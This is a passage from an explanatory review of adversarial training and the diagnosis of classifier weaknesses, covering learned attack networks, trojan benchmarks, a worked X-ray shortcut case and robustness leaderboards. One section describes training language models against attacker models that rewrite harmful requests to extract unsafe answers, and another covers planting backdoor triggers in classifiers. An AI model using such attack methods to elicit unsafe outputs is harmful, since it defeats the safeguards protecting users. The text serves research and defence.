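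This can happen because the min-max objective limits the loss only for perturbations that the training attack can produce, and each kind of attack covers a different part of the perturbation budget. A classifier can defeat FGSM by making its loss flat at the original image, which the gradient penalty encourages, even if the loss rises steeply a little further away. An attack network trains on gradients at images it has already altered, so it can learn to reach those steeper regions.

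The attack network has a different limitation, its width. It is fully connected, with 300 units in each hidden layer, so before the cap its perturbations lie in a space of at most 300 dimensions. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the network can represent a much smaller share of the possible perturbations on CIFAR-10. Training a classifier against it there covers few of the perturbations FGSM can produce. This is a guess from the architecture, but it would explain the reversal between the two datasets.

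The penalty made a clear difference to the network-hardened classifiers in only one setting, MNIST with a budget of 0.4. There, a fresh attack network caused an error rate of 36.4% in the classifier trained with the penalty and 89.7% in the one trained with plain alternation. On CIFAR-10, the two methods performed about equally.

A broader defence would train the classifier against whichever of several attack types currently does the most damage. Hamm and Mehra write down this objective but leave it for future work because of the computation required.

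### Adversarial Noise Training

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) restricted their challenger much more tightly and added safeguards against forgetting and getting stuck. They wanted image classifiers to cope with ordinary disturbances such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. They tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 such corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

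The challenger generates noise without using the photograph as input. It passes random numbers from a normal distribution through four layers of 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution combines the colour channels at a single pixel and ignores neighbouring pixels, so the network applies the same function to each pixel's random numbers separately. It can learn how often to produce strong or weak noise, and in which colours, but it can't learn to produce shapes. The layer sizes imply that it has fewer than 1,000 parameters.

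The method then scales the noise to a fixed total size, so the challenger cannot use less. In the main version, this size matches the average for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is heavy and plainly visible.

Training starts from a ResNet-50 that already classifies ImageNet well, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a noise generator against the current classifier. Its initial weights make it output Gaussian noise.
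2. Alternate updates of the generator and the classifier. In each of the classifier's batches, leave 50% of the images clean, add the current generator's noise to 30%, and add noise from randomly chosen earlier generators to 20%.
3. Save copies of the generator at regular intervals to supply this past noise.
4. After every third of a pass through the training data, discard the generator and train a new one from scratch against the current classifier.

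The clean images serve the same purpose as the raw images in lens training, and the past noise keeps the classifier from forgetting earlier attacks. A generator that has found one damaging kind of noise improves it in small steps and may never find a very different kind that would now work better. A fresh generator has a chance to find it. Training uses about 240 generators over 80 passes, and the published examples show that they settled on noticeably different noise distributions. Rusak and colleagues call the restarts crucial for training a robust classifier.

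The comparison that matters most is with plain Gaussian noise, added to half of the images in each batch with no challenger involved:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, all corruptions | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, no past noise | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
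| Adversarial noise, 3×3 patterns | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |

Gaussian noise alone accounts for 10.2 of the 11.9 points gained on the full benchmark. The last column is a fairer test, because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise and similar corruptions. There the challenger adds only 0.6 points to the baseline's gain of 4.8, a difference too small to be sure of without repeated training runs. Without the past noise, adversarial training did worse than the baseline, so the challenger helped only when forgetting was prevented.

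In the version with 3×3 patterns, one layer can combine neighbouring pixels, so the noise can form small blobs. Accuracy on snow, which looks similar, rose from 36% to 39%, but the overall score did not improve. On MNIST-C, the equivalent benchmark for digits, adversarial and Gaussian noise both scored 92.4%. They were also within about a point of each other on ImageNet-C when Rusak and colleagues added stylized photographs to the training data.

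The challenger made a much bigger difference to robustness against worst-case noise. The researchers increased the noise on each image until the classifier got it wrong, then recorded the median noise size at which this happened. The ordinary classifier tolerated Gaussian noise of size 39.0 but learned noise of only 15.7. Gaussian training roughly doubled both figures, to 74.8 and 31.8, and left the ratio between them almost unchanged. Adversarial training raised them to 136.7 and 95.4. For the learned-noise test, the researchers trained four generators from scratch against each finished classifier, a sensible precaution because the generator left over from joint training may be stuck or out of date.

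### Learning how to search

A small generator makes joint training manageable but leaves most perturbations untried. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, instead kept PGD's repeated search for each image and trained a network to choose the steps.

The researchers had noticed that PGD's fixed step size was reducing robustness. On MNIST, choosing each step size by trial and error during training raised the classifier's accuracy from 86.1% to 88.0% against an attack improved in the same way. But trying several sizes at every step is slow. Every search in adversarial training involves the same classifier and the same loss, so the researchers reasoned that a network could learn a good rule for all of them.

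Their optimizer is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. For each pixel value it receives the current gradient $g_t$ and a memory $h_t$ of ten numbers, and computes

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the pixel value, which the method then projects back into the budget. The same $U$, $V$ and $W$ apply to every pixel, so the optimizer has only $10 + 10 + 100 = 120$ parameters. Xiong and Hsieh left out the usual constant terms because these would keep changing the image even after the gradient reached zero.

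The search runs for ten steps. The optimizer learns to maximize $\sum_t t\,L_t$, where $L_t$ is the classifier's loss after step $t$, so the loss at later steps counts more, but the loss at early steps still counts. The classifier trains on the final images, and both networks update after each batch.

This method combines a per-input attack with a learned one. It still requires the target's gradients at every step, but its amortization gap is smaller. Ten learned steps cut the accuracy of a PGD-trained VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10 to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% for ten PGD steps and 40.75% for 100 PGD steps.

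Joint training with the optimizer modestly improved robustness. The figures below are the lowest accuracies under the attacks the researchers tried, for two standard training objectives. TRADES is a variant that also rewards accuracy on clean images.

| Data and classifier | PGD training | With learned optimizer | TRADES | With learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 94.28% | 95.51% | 95.50% | 95.80% |
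| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.75% | 42.89% | 45.95% | 47.23% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 45.13% | 45.98% | 52.68% | 54.11% |

Training with the learned optimizer took about twice as long as with PGD. An earlier method that used a convolutional generator with 500,944 parameters took about seven times as long per pass as the learned optimizer and produced a less robust VGG-16, at 34.27%. The tests used only PGD, one other optimization attack and the two learned attacks, so the gains might be smaller against a wider range of attacks.

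The optimizer is of little use for diagnosis because its 120 parameters encode a way to increase the loss and hold no information about what the classifier relies on.

### The same problems between language models

Much of the recent work on joint training sets one language model against another. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get unsafe answers, and the defender learns to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. The training loop is much the same as with a classifier, except that the target is a chatbot and the training signal is a reward instead of a gradient. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, freezes the attacker while it trains the defender on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

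The defender in these systems can also become too strong too soon. The attacker learns by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same request, so it learns nothing if they all fail equally. For this reason, *MAGIC* teaches the attacker to rewrite requests before the game begins, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) pre-trains its attacker on a curriculum.

The game does not have to be zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the two models separate rewards and penalizes them for drifting too far from their starting points. According to the paper, the penalty keeps both models writing readable text, which makes optimization easier.

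Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, propose measures for the two failures that Rusak and colleagues had guarded against. For an attacker stuck in one pattern, they sort attacks into 120 cells, formed by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and compute

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the attacker's distribution over the cells. The ratio is 1 if the attacker uses all cells equally. An attacker that divides its attempts evenly among five cells scores about 0.34. During training, it earns a bonus for filling sparse cells. The attacker names the cell itself, though, so it could in principle collect the bonus by giving an old trick a new label. The method relies on the attacker's initial training, a reward for correct formatting and a later audit to limit this.

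Their measure of forgetting works less well. It takes attacks that succeeded at an earlier time and computes how much their success rate has risen since then, but that rate was already high. In Hamm and Mehra's experiment, the error rate on the first set of attacked digits went from 98.3% to 1.5% and back to 84.1%. Most people would call that forgetting, yet the measure would be negative because 84.1% is lower than 98.3%. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since the attack appeared would capture the rise from 1.5% to 84.1%.

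To prevent forgetting, Yu and colleagues keep a pool of successful attacks and replay those most likely to work now. Each attack has a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$, which shrink by a factor of 0.9 every round so that old evidence fades. The estimated threat is

$$\frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

The method draws a random value from each attack's probability distribution and replays the attacks with the highest draws, so it sometimes replays uncertain ones too. It deletes an attack if the estimate is below 0.45 and $s + f$ exceeds 2. A new attack starts with one success, for an estimate of 0.67. If the defender refuses it in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49 and the attack stays in the pool. A second refusal in the following round lowers the estimate to 0.38, and the method deletes the attack. The pool then no longer protects against relapse on that attack, even if both refusals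 were luck.

### Attacks that people write

This hardening is of limited use if people attack in ways the challenger never tried, and it may not protect even against ordinary disturbances such as fog. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had hardened with standard adversarial training on small pixel changes. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1%, ten points below an ordinary ResNet-50, and its accuracy in fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model. However, some earlier studies on smaller datasets had found that such training helps with corruptions.

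Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, put the question to attacks written by people. They used Adversarial NLI, a dataset for classifiers that judge whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had written statements to fool a classifier, researchers had trained stronger models partly on those statements, and annotators had then attacked the new models, for three rounds in all. Sinha and colleagues trained a classifier on the human attacks from round 1, added various synthetic attacks, and measured its accuracy on all three rounds:

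| Synthetic attacks added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler (replaces predictive words) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack (replaces vulnerable words) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation with a check on the label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The word-replacement attacks lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2 and barely changed it on round 3. The researchers then trained a language model on the human attacks from round 1 to generate imitations of them, which raised accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 by 7 to 11 points. In the last version, a small classifier also steers the generated text towards its intended label.

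A high success rate did not make an attack useful for training. This is a problem for joint training, where the challenger's only objective is to fool the classifier. Among examples with correct labels, TextFooler fooled the classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87–88% for the two kinds of imitation and 67% for the human attacks of round 2. Label accuracy did not explain the results either. The researchers checked 100 examples of each kind and found correct labels on 51% of TextFooler's and 39% of the direct imitations.

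However, none of these generators was trained jointly with the classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about challengers that are. The benefit also depended on having enough human attacks for the language model to imitate. With about 1,000 attacks, accuracy on the later rounds was 4 to 7 points above the baseline, but with 500 it was below the baseline on round 2. On a second task, detecting hate speech, the gains on later rounds were about 0.02 in AUC, roughly equal to the standard errors.

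The main limitation is that annotators had already written the later human attacks to fool other models, and nobody attacked the newly hardened classifiers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that people might adapt, and leave that test for future work.

Recent evidence on language models is mixed. Yu and colleagues report that their jointly trained defender resists attacks outside its training distribution better than earlier methods, without losing general ability. But *The Autonomy Tax* found that SecAlign raises false alarms on harmless text, which suggests that a hardened model can learn the vocabulary of known attacks, and a person could avoid those words. Neither result shows how well a jointly trained defender resists human attackers. Yu and colleagues tested theirs with benchmarks and automated attackers, and false alarms don't measure how many real attacks get through.

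## From a drop in accuracy to an identified dependency

Suppose a hospital is testing a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "healthy". The hospital's portable scanner prints a small label in the corner of every image, and staff use it mostly for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. (The hospital and its numbers in this section are invented.) The classifier gets 92.4% of 1,000 test images right. The testers then train a challenger against it, a lens penalized for the squared change it makes to each image, and accuracy falls to 64.4%. The difference images are brightest in the corner where the scanner prints its label. The challenger blots out the label on images that have one and draws a smudge there on images that don't.

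The fall proves that the classifier has a weakness, since anyone can run the altered images through it and count the errors. That the classifier relies on the scanner label is a further claim, and at least four explanations fit the evidence so far:

- The classifier relied on the label, and the challenger removed or imitated it.
- The classifier does badly on unnatural images, and almost any smudge would have had the same effect.
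- The edits changed the right answer, for instance by covering the only diseased part of a lung.
- The corner is simply where this challenger can most easily make changes, much as Baluja and Fischer's networks favoured edges because they could not reproduce them exactly.

Several of these may be true at once, so the testers need to know how much of the 28-point fall each one can explain.

### A checking procedure

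1. Apply random changes of the same size. If they do as much damage, the classifier is sensitive to disturbance in general, and the challenger's choice of edit means little.
2. Run the challenger on images it did not train on. A large challenger can memorise peculiarities of its training images.
3. Train several challengers, with different random starting weights (seeds) and different budgets. An edit that only one run produces may be an accident of that run. A large enough budget also lets a challenger change the right answer, so an expert should read some altered images at each budget.
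4. Try the altered images on a second classifier. If it learned from the same data and also fails, the data probably taught both of them the weakness. If it never had a chance to learn the cue and still fails, the edit must be doing harm in some other way.
5. Plant a known shortcut in a copy of the training data, and see whether the challenger finds it. Otherwise nobody knows how often the search misses a real fault.
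6. Change the suspected feature directly, without the challenger, and then retrain the classifier on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. The direct change tests whether this classifier uses the feature, and retraining tests whether the training data caused it.

### The scanner label, check by check

Random noise with the same total squared change leaves accuracy at 92.1%, but this is a weak control because random contributions mostly cancel. Moving the challenger's own smudges to the opposite corner is a better control because it keeps their texture and contrast, and it leaves accuracy at 91.0%. The most demanding comparison is a new challenger with the same budget that cannot change the label's corner. It lowers accuracy to 84.0%, so the classifier evidently has other weaknesses, but changes to the label's corner reduce accuracy the most.

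On new patients, the original challenger lowers accuracy to 65.1%, almost the same as in the earlier test. The testers split the data by patient because two scans of one person look alike. Of five challengers trained with different seeds, four edit the corner. The fifth darkens the edges of the lungs and lowers accuracy only to 79%, so a tester who ran only that one would have missed the label in the corner.

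A radiologist then reads 100 altered images and agrees with the original diagnosis on 97. Changed diagnoses can therefore explain only about three percentage points of the fall in accuracy. When the testers cut the penalty for altering an image to a quarter of its original value, the challengers start painting over the lungs, and agreement drops to 71. Errors at that lower penalty would be weak evidence about the classifier.

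The altered images reduce the accuracy of a second classifier, trained on the same data with a different random seed, to 68%. The accuracy of a classifier from a hospital that prints no labels falls only from 90.0% to 89.2%. This difference is strong evidence against a general sensitivity to smudges.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) offers a template for planting the shortcut. It put a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of a classifier's training photographs of dogs, in 17 steps, then added the square to photographs of ships to see whether the classifier would call them dogs. The classifier with the planted shortcut should match the real one in architecture and training settings. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* found that when the position of a white patch revealed the class, vision transformers relied on it most and convolutional networks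 least, and that a higher learning rate increased the reliance.

The hospital's testers add a small cross to a corner of some images. When the cross appears on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the healthy ones, all five challengers edit it. At 60% and 40%, only one of the five does. None edits it when it is equally common in both classes, so the challengers are not simply editing anything that stands out in a corner.

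Finally, the testers edit the label by hand, erasing it where it is present and copying it in where it is absent. They then retrain the classifier with all labels blanked out of the training images:

| Test images | Number | Original classifier | Original classifier, label switched by hand | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with label | 400 | 98% | 72% | 90% |
| Pneumonia, no label | 100 | 70% | 95% | 88% |
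| Healthy, with label | 50 | 60% | 94% | 86% |
| Healthy, no label | 450 | 96% | 63% | 91% |
| All | 1,000 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.1% |

Switching the label lowers accuracy by 21 points, so the label alone can account for about three-quarters of the 28-point drop the challenger causes. The two middle rows may be the most convincing part of the table, because the edits in those rows make the classifier more accurate, which would not happen if it merely did badly on edited images.

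Retraining lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points, because the label did predict pneumonia at this hospital. But accuracy averaged over the four groups, the measure Bender and colleagues used, rises from 81.0% to 88.8%. Their tumour task is a real-world counterpart to the scanner case, because a classifier can learn each hospital's way of staining tissue.

### The same distinction in text

A cue can predict the label in a dataset without any particular classifier using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for the same task as Adversarial NLI. The odds ratio is 2.86, but a model trained on MNLI may or may not rely on the word.

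In this method, a language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any text for the pattern. Statistical tests discard patterns that don't predict a label. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove it, the code confirms that it is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is preserved. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the label it predicts.

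The method confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT, a widely used language model, and 6 for the similar model RoBERTa. Both models had the same training data, so a classifier can fail the test even if another trained on the same data passes. On film reviews, the method found correlated patterns but none that the classifier exploited, and retraining to remove those correlations didn't help. This is reassuring because it suggests that retraining does not automatically improve a classifier.

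One weakness is that when a text contains several confirmed patterns, the default edit removes them together and credits each one, so a pattern that the model ignores could get credit for another pattern's effect. The hospital's testers would have the same problem if they erased the scanner label and a visible bed frame in one edit. On a dataset of toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and preserves the others.

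### Faint changes that carry real evidence

The challenger that had to leave the corner unchanged still lowered accuracy to 84.0%. Suppose it did so through faint changes around the lungs that no radiologist can describe. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes can carry real information about the label, so they are not necessarily noise.

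They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a useful, non-robust feature has

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

To test whether such features matter in practice, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

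1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target label, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Add the image to a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on that set alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier would have learned nothing useful about real cats. It did far better than guessing, which would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on a nine-class version of ImageNet:

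| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, a perturbation may add a little visible evidence for the target label, and a later analysis found that this leak could account for a small amount of accuracy. Fixed targets rule out this explanation. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. Visible features therefore lower the test accuracy, so the 43.7% must come from the faint features.

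Even when the difference image is unreadable, the challenger may have removed or forged something that really does predict the label, so an unreadable image is not evidence of a quirk in the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, which could explain why a second classifier can fail on the same edits.

Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. A tester could therefore repeat the relabelling experiment with images from a challenger trained towards fixed wrong labels. If a new classifier trained on those images can recognise ordinary ones, the challenger was manipulating real evidence.

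Even if the drop in accuracy were traced to a non-robust feature, it would still be unclear what kind of evidence that feature was. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes two possibilities. The feature might respond to an artifact of the dataset that is unrelated to the object, or it might respond to a small part of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so be entangled with the robust feature that a person would recognise.

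They trained classifiers on relabelled images like those above, so that only non-robust features were useful. Then they tested the classifiers on images rebuilt to match the features of a robust classifier, so that only robust features should have predicted the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers would have scored no better than chance. With random targets, the classifiers scored 21–23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images and 24–31% on nine-class ImageNet. With fixed targets, they scored 11–14% and 22–24%.

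So some entanglement exists, but in the stricter version of the experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely above chance. The experiment also depends on the rebuilt images containing no other useful features, which the method can only approximate. The experiment is better evidence that entangled features exist than for any claim about how common they are.

The faint changes around the lungs might exploit the classifier's reliance on a scanner artifact, or they might disturb part of a genuine sign of pneumonia. In the second case, the dependency would not be a shortcut, and training the classifier to ignore it could weaken its use of the sign itself.

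### Patch Shortcuts: a readable proxy for a closed model

When testers can't see inside a classifier, they can look for cues in a more transparent model and then test those cues on the classifier. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) did this in *Patch Shortcuts* for a ResNet-50 that classified street scenes by whether they contained a car, using only the classifier's training data and predictions.

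Their proxy was a BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. The patches were 17 pixels wide, in images of 100 by 160 pixels. Because no patch can affect another's score, the map of scores shows exactly which patches raised the proxy's score for "car". The BagNet was nearly as accurate as the ResNet-50 (97.0% against 97.5%).

Rosenzweig and colleagues selected patches whose "car" score was in the top 1%, then used pixel-level labels to discard any that contained part of a car. Many of the remaining patches showed buildings, vegetation or rubbish bins. The researchers copied each patch to 198 positions in the image it came from, one at a time, and counted how often the closed model changed its answer to "car".

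| Patch copied into the image | Average number of successful positions out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Suspected shortcut | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
| Suspected shortcut, replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| Suspected shortcut, pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

These controls are a good model for the random-change check. Shuffling keeps the colours and sharp border of the pasted patch but destroys its content, so the gap between 5.3 and 20.6 suggests that the content matters. The comparison with random patches is less favourable to the method, because they were 58% as successful as the suspected ones. Much of the effect therefore comes from pasting in any piece of the street.

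The proxy is not a challenger, since nobody trained it to cause errors, and it can only identify candidate cues that fit inside a small patch. A closed model that relied on the layout of the whole road would pass this test. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggested retraining with the patches as future work but did not try it.

### Benchmarks with planted faults

Researchers can also plant faults to compare diagnostic methods, because they then know the right answer. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 "trojans" in an ImageNet classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong label. Four triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were natural objects, such as a fork, which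 produced the label "cicada".

Relabelling about one in 3,000 images for each patch or style, and one in 1,500 for each object, was enough to plant these triggers. The patches and styles then produced the wrong label 82–100% of the time, and the objects 31–43% of the time.

The researchers tested nine methods that generate images to reveal what triggers a label. One of them fine-tunes an image generator to produce a range of damaging patches, which makes it a challenger in the strict sense. For each method, 100 people saw the method's ten best images for every trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method, 49% of answers were correct, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

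When 16 heat-map methods were tested on images that already contained a patch trigger, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger. A heat map that agrees with a challenger's difference image therefore only weakly confirms it.

The following year, an entry with a fine-tuned generator beat the 49% record, as Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. That entry and one other also identified all four secret triggers in a further set (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), but the style triggers remained hard to identify. Both winning methods compared the faulty classifier with a clean one, which works well if a clean counterpart exists.

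*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark of 130 object recognisers with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds at the beach. The paper's agent, SAIA, is a language model that proposes a dependency, generates or edits images to test it, and predicts which new images will score high or low. If the predictions fail, SAIA revises the hypothesis and tries again.

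SAIA's predictions improved over successive rounds and beat those of agents without this check. When the planted dependency was strong, a language-model judge chose SAIA's descriptions over the alternatives about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. SAIA also reported that a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, YOLOv8, relied on the presence of crosswalks.

Both benchmarks are probably easier than real diagnosis. Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, as their designers point out. Li and colleagues created the faults in the 130 recognisers by lowering a detector's score whenever the chosen attribute was missing, rather than through training. A method that fails on such clear-cut faults seems unlikely to do well on messier ones, but success is weaker evidence of how a method would perform on them.

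### What a failed search leaves open

If a challenger finds nothing, the classifier may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Planted shortcuts help to tell these apart. Suppose a single run finds a certain kind of fault with probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^k$$

The hospital's challengers found the weak cross in one run out of five, so $p$ is roughly 0.2, and five runs would all miss such a cue about 33% of the time. They found the strong cross every time, so five failures would be good evidence against a cue of that strength. But the runs share an architecture and a budget. If these don't allow the necessary edit, $p$ is zero, and more runs won't help. Failing to find a corner mark is therefore almost no evidence about whether the classifier relies on the exposure of the whole image.

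A search can also miss an attribute when the classifier can rely on either of two. Li and colleagues built five recognisers that needed two attributes together and five that needed just one of the two, whichever was present. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the first group. It found both in only 20% of the second, probably because it stopped after finding one.

This problem is harder for a challenger that removes cues. Suppose the X-ray classifier answers "pneumonia" if it detects either the scanner label or a bed frame. When both are present, erasing one doesn't change the answer, so the challenger gets no reward until it erases both. Even a direct intervention would miss the dependency if the testers only erased the label. They also need to add the label to images that have neither cue.

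### Classifiers that ignore meaningful changes

Some faults are invisible to a challenger because of its goal. Write $c(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $t(x)$ for the true label. A challenger looks for a change with

$$c(x') \neq c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad t(x') = t(x)$$

The opposite fault is excessive invariance, where the truth changes and the answer stays the same:

$$c(x') = c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad t(x') \neq t(x)$$

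Rosenzweig and colleagues cite Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) for the finding that networks are often invariant to concepts that matter for the task, as well as too sensitive to ones that don't. The classifier in the scanner case has both faults. If someone replaced the diseased lungs in a labelled image with healthy ones, the correct answer would change to "healthy", but the classifier might still output "pneumonia". A challenger rewarded for changing the classifier's output would earn nothing for producing that image, because the output would stay the same.

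Reversing the challenger's goal, so that it makes the largest change that leaves the classifier's answer the same, would work only if somebody also specified which changes should alter the answer. Most of what a good classifier ignores is irrelevant, so the challenger could otherwise earn its reward by repainting the background.

The hospital's testers take 100 pneumonia images with a scanner label, and a radiologist replaces the lungs in each with healthy lungs from another patient's image. The original classifier still classifies 41 of the edited images as pneumonia, compared with 12 for the retrained one. When they make the same replacement in 100 pneumonia images without a label, the original classifier classifies only 5 as pneumonia. The editing leaves the same seams in both sets, so the seams can't explain the difference between 41 and 5.

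## How the results compare with standard robustness tests

The hospital's testers used a challenger to find out what their classifier relied on. A standard robustness test has the narrower aim of estimating robust accuracy under a fixed budget. Many groups run the same test on the same images, so they can compare their classifiers. Challenger results can rarely be compared this way, because each challenger has its own goal and limits.

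### AutoAttack

The most common test uses CIFAR-10 images and lets every pixel value move by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. Most testers run it with AutoAttack, a set of four per-input attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020:

- APGD-CE takes repeated gradient steps, as PGD does, but adjusts its own step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the classifier's scores.
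- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a different label, and the tester then checks whether that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the classifier's outputs but not its gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks don't need tuning for each classifier, which removes a common source of inflated results. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended classifiers and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

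Small departures from the procedure can still shift the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which posed little threat to the classifiers it tested, and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the published ones.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, supplemented by stronger results from outside researchers. The scores on a late-2020 version of its website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, help explain why people wanted a leaderboard. An ordinary classifier got 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and 0.00% under attack. Also under attack, four classifiers from published defence papers scored below 2%, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and the top entry scored 65.87%.

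The best robust accuracy has since risen by about 10 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued the 186 hardened classifiers on the leaderboard in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, MeanSparse, had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it still failed on about a quarter of the images under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, gives first place to a different classifier with the same architecture, WideResNet-94-16.

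| Images and limit | Classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

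The means include old entries, so they reflect the field's history more than its current state. Bunzel's main interest is the last column, which shows the loss of clean accuracy, because papers on robustness seldom report it. Where possible, the column compares each classifier with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture, but about half of the comparisons use a related architecture. The exact matches alone give losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points.

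### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can fail against an unusual defence for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, but its maintainers point out that these attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardized. They therefore restrict which kinds of classifier may enter, and exclude those with zero gradients.

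Randomness is a typical case. If a classifier draws random numbers $r$ each time it runs, its gradient changes from one run to the next, and an attack that follows a single gradient may wander. An adapted attack averages the gradient over $K$ draws:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y;\, r_k)$$

Diffusion-based purification defences use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it. Many earlier tests of these defences were flawed. According to Talluri, the defences' robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random draws.

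In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from artificial oscillators with random starting states. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 draws. This is higher than the leaderboard's 75.28%, but they warn that the two tests don't match. They also tried Square Attack, attacks developed on another classifier, and PGD with between 10 and 100 steps. These are sensible checks, but an attack designed for oscillators might still be more effective.

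### Why every attack gives an upper bound

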